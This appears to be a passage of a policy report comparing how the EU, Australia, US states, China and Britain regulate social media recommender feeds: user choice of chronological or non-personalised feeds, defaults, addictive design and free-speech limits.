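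Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps and reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, published on 26 August 2026, that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders. The testing was harder than the group had expected because Meta often shows users different versions of a screen to see which works better. The testers couldn't easily tell whether an odd result was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. The group still disputes whether Meta made every change on time.

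Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reopen the facts. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may again get the same version as the rest of the EU. EDRi welcomed the appeal ruling for Dutch users in *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, but said that Europe "deserves better".

Comparing countries could help answer Fabbri's question of whether people will use the control they have gained. Meta could publish how many people use the alternative feed in the Netherlands and in neighbouring Belgium, before and after January 2026. If use rose much more in the Netherlands, the lasting setting would be a likely reason. If Dutch use barely changed, the old resets were probably not what kept most people on the recommender feed.

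Liability law may give platforms another reason to offer users control. Earlier in 2026, the Court of Justice set out a test for when a company is liable for content that its algorithms spread. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) reports that a German court has since named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep hosting protection, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Hof thinks that the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but that its reasoning about user control could still be valuable. A company might take the risk of losing hosting protection more seriously than a capped Dutch penalty.

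### The Commission's findings on addictive design

The Commission has not issued guidance on how platforms should implement Article 27(3). Its 2026 findings about recommenders concern addictive use instead. In July it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram breach the Act through features that encourage such use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Fabbri quotes the Commission as listing "highly personalised recommendations" among the features that "fuel the user's urge to keep scrolling". The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed the risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

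In February 2026, the Commission had issued a similar preliminary finding against TikTok that also covered its highly personalised recommender. A preliminary finding does not establish that a company broke the law. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. Only a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and an order to change the design.

A feed can be addictive without harming public debate. The Commission might worry that a recommender that showed someone four hours of cooking videos a day was addictive, even though it would neither hide opposing views nor spread hostility. A feed could also be full of political abuse and still be easy to stop using, so a platform that fixed one problem would not necessarily have fixed the other.

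### The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed two more laws in the autumn of 2026, neither of which has been adopted. The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, is meant to make the internet safer for children. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative and addictive design. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this second proposal would leave age checks to the KIDS Act, and that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have yet to take positions on it.

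Consumer law usually concerns purchases, and people don't pay to scroll through most feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act avoids this limit by treating the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A design that keeps people scrolling could then be unfair even if nobody buys anything.

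Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business with an online interface. It comes with a list of practices that would always be illegal, including repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. This item could plausibly cover an app that keeps urging users of a chronological feed to return to the algorithmic one.

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app on consecutive days. Companies would mostly have to let people switch these features off. That would change how a feed delivers posts more than which posts it selects. Someone who turned off uninterrupted scrolling might have to tap a button after every ten posts, but the same ranking could still choose those posts.

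Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. The Commission had considered requiring companies to disable such features by default, but rejected this in its impact assessment, partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

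The default could matter far more than whether a switch exists. If only 4% of users changed a setting, uninterrupted scrolling would keep running for 96% if it were on by default, but for only 4% if it were off by default. The Commission's concern about disruption is therefore realistic, but it also implies that an off switch will change little for most people.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt into these features. That figure is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action or didn't respond. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. Companies made the process of consenting to tracking needlessly difficult, and people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. She expects the same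 to happen with badly designed feed controls, and warns that companies might use an off switch as a defence against claims that a feature is manipulative.

### Different aims need different evidence

These rules all affect feeds, but evidence that supports one of them may be irrelevant to another.

| Rule | Status | Main aim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 27 and 38 | Law | Users' control over what they see | People want the choice, and can find and keep it |
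| Risk assessment, civic discourse | Law | Public debate and elections | Ranking makes debate worse or distorts elections |
| Risk assessment, wellbeing | Law | Physical and mental health | Design causes compulsive or harmful use |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposal | Compulsive or excessive use | Features keep people online longer than they intend |
| KIDS Act | Proposal | Children's safety | Harm to children |

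Justifying the rules on choice takes the least evidence, because they rest on users' autonomy. A study that found no effect on polarization would not undermine Article 38, although it would undermine the claim that the article protects democracy by breaking up echo chambers.

Platforms that must assess risks to civic discourse have to rely on disputed evidence about how feeds affect users' exposure and attitudes. Meta could cite the 2020 experiment in its defence, and a critic of X could cite the one from 2023. Both experiments took place in the United States, so neither shows conclusively how feeds affect users in Europe.

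The evidence is clearer on time spent, which the chronological feed reduced in the 2020 experiment. But people who spend less time on an app may not use it less compulsively, and participants moved some of that time to other apps. The experiment included only adults, so it offers little guidance on rules for children.

The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. That total covers much more than feeds, since the proposal also deals with matters such as subscriptions and games, but it does not include harm to public debate. People who scroll less may come across less news, as seems to have happened to the Facebook participants in 2020. A rule that reduces compulsive use could therefore leave users a little less informed.

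## Feed laws outside the European Union

The Digital Services Act gives Europeans a feed without profiling only if they look for it. Australia plans to make platforms ask people which feed they want to see first, under a law that its Parliament passed on 25 November 2026. New York and California have laws that restrict personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. Since 2022, China has required platforms to let users turn off personalised feeds. In the United States, platforms argue that ranking posts is a form of speech, an argument that could limit how American laws can regulate feeds.

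### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

The Australian government announced its plan for feed choice on 8 September 2026, together with a draft law. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia has barred younger children from having social media accounts since December 2025.

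Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "genuine and enduring choice", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). An app that returned to recommendations after every restart, as Facebook did in the Netherlands, would not give users an enduring choice.

The feed choice is a small part of the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to protect Australians from serious harms they can foresee. The governing Labor Party lacks a Senate majority and the conservative opposition rejected the bill, so Labor needed the Greens' votes. The Senate then passed it by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

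The Greens obtained much higher penalties in return. The government had proposed a maximum of A$109.2 million. The maximum is now that sum or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court sets the actual amount. The 5% maximum applies above a turnover of A$2.184 billion. A company with a turnover of A$100 billion could face a penalty of A$5 billion, about 46 times the original maximum. Communications Minister Anika Wells noted that 5% lies between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6% (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

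The Greens also won a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach their duty, and an external complaints body as a quicker alternative to court. In the Netherlands, Meta argued that a private group had no right to enforce the EU's feed rules in a national court. Australian users should have a stronger legal basis for suing, provided that failing to offer the feed choice counts as a breach of the duty, as it did in the September draft.

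### What the law leaves to later rules

Australia's online safety vote gave the minister power to decide which services must offer users a choice of default feed and how the controls must work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The vote itself did not give users a new control. The government is consulting on the rules, and the broader duty of care has a 12-month transition.

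The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would leave much to the minister, who could require "specified online services to provide specified user empowerment tools". Such tools let users manage how a service's design features work for them, for example by controlling what kind of content it recommends. These provisions don't mention a default feed, followed accounts or chronological order. Parliament later amended the bill, but GeekRadar describes the same division between the Act and the rules.

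The government's description specifies which accounts supply a follow-only feed, but not how a platform must order their posts. Unless the rules prevent it, Instagram could rank them by predicted engagement, which could still create a filter bubble. GeekRadar points out that choosing that feed also doesn't stop the app from collecting data about the user.

The rules will also have to set a default for people who ignore the notification, and that default could greatly change the law's effect even if everyone is offered the same choice. Suppose 10% of users choose the follow-only feed, 30% choose recommendations and 60% close the message without choosing. If the default is recommendations, 90% of users end up with them, compared with 30% if the default is the follow-only feed.

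A third difficulty is the definition of a recommender. Under the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information it has associated with a user's account. A list of followed accounts is such information, so on a literal reading even a plain chronological feed counts as a recommender, while a national list of the most-liked posts does not. The rules will need a narrower definition to distinguish between the two feeds the government has promised.

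### Whether a chronological feed is worse

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that "the average user experience gets much worse" with a chronological feed. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes his reasons from an interview with Australia's ABC. Mosseri said that companies, brands and publishers fill the feed and drown out creators, and friends even more. He also said that users miss more content and spend "a lot less time on the platform".

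His point about brands is plausible, since chronological feeds reward accounts that post often, but it is an objection to chronological order, which the Australian plan may not require. A follow-only feed could put friends' posts first without predicting anything about the user, if the user had marked which accounts were friends. The user could also unfollow some brands.

Mosseri is also right that people spend less time on Instagram with a chronological feed. In the 2020 experiment, it cut their time by about 11%. Less time doesn't prove a worse experience, though, and Schoon found it telling that Mosseri listed it among the drawbacks. The 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues supports Mosseri better, since it found that Twitter users slightly preferred their ranked feeds overall, though not for political tweets.

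A claim about the average user is a much stronger argument against making everyone use a chronological feed than against offering one, because people who prefer recommendations can keep them. Wells made this point in a speech quoted in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026): "if you're happy to stick with your algorithm, you can do that, too."

### The researchers who call an off switch the wrong fix

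In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, the Australian researchers Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) object to the plan for a different reason. They support the duty of care and want people to have more control over their feeds, but they argue that the phrase "the algorithm" lumps together advertising, addictive design, harmful recommendations and political polarization, and that no single switch could deal with them all.

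Platforms also use algorithms to detect spam, remove banned material and search through more posts than anyone could read. A chronological feed still depends on rules about what to include and in what order. So the researchers think a government should ask what a ranking system rewards and whose interests it serves. Their example is YouTube, which worked with outside experts to spread out videos that may harm teenagers who watch many of them, such as endless make-up videos for girls. They say Australians under 16 have lost that protection because the age limit bars them from having the accounts it applied to.

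Angus and colleagues also think that choosing between two feeds designed by the same company gives people little control. They would like feeds that favour the accounts a user loves most or let users adjust the ranking goals, and they mention Bluesky's custom feeds as a model.

Under the draft law, a minister could require sliders or outside feeds as "user empowerment tools", since the draft allows tools to be specified by the amount or kind of control they give. Getting people to use them is harder. Few people have used custom feeds and feed settings so far, whereas a single question on opening the app at least reaches every user. A government could also require both, starting with the question.

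The economist Sinclair Davidson called the choice redundant because X and most other platforms already have a "Following" tab. First Principles Policy (2026) argues in *Duty of choice* that such tabs are a crude form of choice and that the government's two-feed plan has the same flaw. Davidson also overlooks the difference between a tab that people must open on each visit and a default that stays in place.

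Some supporters may also expect too much of the switch. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), the public health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomes the plan because it could protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It might do so if those claims come from strangers' posts, but it won't help people who follow the influencers making them. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 also had a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed.

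### Recommendations off by default

Others thought the plan did not go far enough. The Greens and the campaign group Teach Us Consent wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. Most of the experts in Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) also preferred that model, though they expected it to be more divisive and to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies.

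Their main worry was that users would leave the default setting unchanged. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told Pearlman that decades of default settings have made users passive, and that nobody knows what they will do with the new control. She wants an independent body to oversee the option and a campaign to explain it. Ellese Ferdinands of the University of Sydney also preferred opt-in but expects many people to switch, citing the fashion for "scroll-free Sundays". That seems optimistic, because people who take a day off social media may want to use it less without wanting a different feed.

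Information Age reports that the government called the plan neither "opt in" nor "opt out" and said the tools would provide both options. Albanese defended leaving the decision to users: "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." This position is coherent if the aim is autonomy, but if the aim is to change what most Australians see, the most important part of the plan is how it treats people who never answer.

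### Censorship and the minister's powers

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the election due in 2028. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected that the draft had weak safeguards for free speech and journalism and gave the communications minister too much power. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm and penalties of 5% of revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

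These objections are strongest against the duty to protect people from harmful material. A platform that faces a fine of billions for leaving a post up, and none for taking it down, has a reason to remove too much. The requirement to offer a choice of feeds doesn't create that incentive, because it doesn't require platforms to remove posts.

In comments quoted by Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, the US embassy warned against letting regulators impose "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The government's plan imposes neither, since users may keep their recommendations. But the power in the draft was broad enough that a later minister might try to impose them. The draft also required the minister to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's independent online safety regulator, before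 making certain decisions, but not before making rules on user empowerment tools. So the Liberal Party's complaint about ministerial power had some basis, at least for the draft.

Albanese replied that the law "is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control". He also told Parliament that Australians would now decide what they see "rather than someone in the United States deciding". Wells responded to the American warnings by saying "we're a sovereign nation", according to Cyber Daily. Albanese's reply holds for the feed choice, but it doesn't address the worry about over-removal, which concerns a different part of the Act.

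Despite the dispute over political speech, the law barely deals with politics. The draft's list of serious harms includes child abuse material, threats, terrorism and incitement to self-harm. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) sees little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to democracy, electoral integrity or media freedom, which are all central to the EU's law. Australia may therefore change more people's feeds than Europe has, without asking platforms to assess whether those feeds damage public debate.

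### Federal bills in the United States

In the United States, Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021, when members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill would have required large platforms to tell users about the recommender feed and let them switch easily to an alternative. The recommender feed could have remained the default.

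The bill distinguishes two kinds of ranking by the data they use. An "opaque algorithm" orders posts using personal data that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose, such as browsing history. An "input-transparent algorithm" uses only data that the user expressly provided for that purpose, such as search terms or a list of followed accounts. The second definition avoids the problem in Australia's draft definition, because following an account is an express request for its posts. A chronological feed would comply, and so would a list of the country's most-liked posts.

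The bill would have removed the filter bubble in the strict sense, but it would not have addressed selective exposure, so despite its title it would not have guaranteed anyone a more varied feed.

The Senate passed the proposal by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, as part of a package on children's online safety, but the House did not pass the package. Smalley reports that the bill to impose a duty of care on large platforms has stalled in Congress. Another Senate proposal, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would go further for users under 17 by prohibiting personalised recommendations to them.

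### New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritises posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device. It exempts posts from accounts that the user has asked to follow, so a teenager can still have a chronological feed. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

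California's SB 976 uses a similar definition and also allows parents to consent. It first covered users whom a platform knew to be minors. From January 2027, it is due to require platforms to confirm that a user is an adult before providing an addictive feed. This affects adults too, since a platform can't identify minors without also checking adults' ages.

Both states justify their laws by citing the harm that compulsive use does to children's mental health. The laws treat a feed as addictive because it is personalised, whether or not a particular child uses it compulsively, so a non-personalised feed of popular videos is not considered addictive however long a child watches it.

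Settlements are a third way to change feeds. Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, reported on 4 December 2026 that American teenagers can opt out of Instagram's algorithm, which Meta allowed as part of its multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general. American adults did not get the same option. A settlement also avoids a ruling on whether a state could have imposed the change by law.

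### Is ranking protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that interfere with speech or with decisions about which speech to publish. It protects a newspaper editor's choice of articles for the front page, even though other people wrote them. Platforms say that they make the same kind of choice when they compile their feeds. States reply that ranking posts by predicted clicks does not express a message.

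In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate and rank posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had challenged both laws. Florida's law also let users opt out of ranking and see posts in sequence. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that provision and most of the law's other limits on moderation likely unconstitutional.

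The Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' decisions on both laws because neither court had examined the laws' full range of uses. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they remove or demote posts under their own standards. A state can't override those choices merely to produce a better balance of political views.

Under that reasoning, a law against filter bubbles is harder to defend the more openly the legislature says it wants people to see a better mix of opinions, because that aim resembles what the Court rejected. A law about children's sleep or compulsive use is easier to defend, which may help explain why the state laws name those harms.

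The majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett made a similar point in a separate opinion. She wrote that a company is expressing itself if its people decide to remove posts that take a certain view and use an algorithm to find them, but that it may not be if the algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

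Actual feeds combine predictions about users with the platform's own choices. X predicts replies from users' behaviour, but it also chooses how much a reply counts in the ranking and filters out spam. A court could treat the whole feed as expressive because of the weights and filters, or treat the personalised part separately. The second approach would suit the state laws better, because they restrict the use of personal data and leave platforms free to apply content standards.

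In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused in *NetChoice v. Bonta* to block the main limits that California's law places on personalised feeds. The judges said that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about that algorithm, so NetChoice could not settle the question on behalf of all its members, whose systems differ. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content. Two months later, Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits, which allow courts to look at each company's system.

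A law regulating feeds can survive even if courts treat feeds as speech. If the law restricts speech without regard to its content, judges ask whether it serves an important interest and burdens no more speech than it needs to. A law that lets adults opt out of a platform's preferred feed should do better on the second test than a ban, since the platform can still show that feed to everyone else. But platforms could argue that the state is forcing them to publish a feed they would not have designed.

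The speech argument can also expose the companies to liability. A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. The appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not cover them. A New York appeals court disagreed in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a case about a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It held, by three votes to two, that Section 230 protected the platforms' recommendations, and that the First Amendment would protect them if Section 230 did not.

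### China's off switch

China adopted a right to turn off personalisation before the EU's or Australia's law took effect. Its rules on recommendation algorithms came into force on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires services to offer an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. When a user switches them off, the service must stop providing them immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the labels a service uses to personalise their recommendations, such as "football" or "new parent".

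Large Chinese apps, including the video app Douyin, added switches around that time. There is little public evidence about how many people use them or what their feeds contain afterwards, so China's experience can't show whether such a right makes feeds more varied.

The same rules strengthen the state's control of what people see. They require services to uphold "mainstream" values and to display approved information prominently, in places such as home pages, trending lists and pop-ups. These official priorities apply even to users who opt out of a personalised feed. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

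In November 2024 Chinese regulators began a campaign against several abuses of algorithms, including "information cocoons", a term similar to "filter bubbles" that Sunstein coined in 2006. But a Chinese feed that became less personalised and more uniform would no longer be a filter bubble by the definition used in research, even if it included no opposing views. Removing personalisation helps debate only if the remaining posts contain some disagreement.

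### Britain's narrower controls

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest services to give adults tools to see less of certain legal material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders or incite hatred. Under the regulator Ofcom's codes for protecting children, services whose recommenders pose a risk must keep the most harmful material out of children's feeds. Platforms still decide how to rank everything else, and the Act does not create a general right to a chronological feed.

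In January 2026, the government announced a consultation on children's use of social media. Its options included a minimum age and limits on addictive features such as infinite scrolling. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act also addresses addictive features.

### Option, default or ban

| Law or proposal | What it changes | Whom it covers | Main harm or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Adds an option without profiling | Users of very large platforms | Lack of control |
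| Australia, "My Feed, My Way" | Asks users to choose a default | Social media users over 16 | Lack of control |
| US Filter Bubble Transparency bills | Would add an option without undisclosed personal data | Users of large platforms | Hidden personalisation |
| New York and California | Ban personalised feeds without a parent's consent | Under-18s | Compulsive use, mental health |
| China, Article 17 | Adds an option or off switch | Users of recommendation services | Users' rights, within state control of content |
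| UK Online Safety Act | Adds filters for adults and limits recommendations to children | Adults on the largest services, children on riskier ones | Specific harmful material |

The form of a law can matter more than how strict it sounds. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18. If it offers an optional alternative feed and 4% of users find and use it, 40 people stop using the personalised feed. If the platform asks everyone to choose and 20% pick the alternative, 200 people stop. If the law bans personalised feeds for minors without parental consent, and parents consent for 30 of them, 70 people stop, all of them minors.

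Most of the people the ban covers are too young to vote, so it would do little about political posts in adults' feeds and offers no direct test of whether recommender feeds polarize voters. Australia's plan could reach far more adults, depending on how the rules treat people who don't choose a feed. The draft law allowed the eSafety Commissioner to demand reports on how well a platform's measures work. If the final Act keeps that power, the Commissioner could ask how many people chose each feed and how many still had it a year later.
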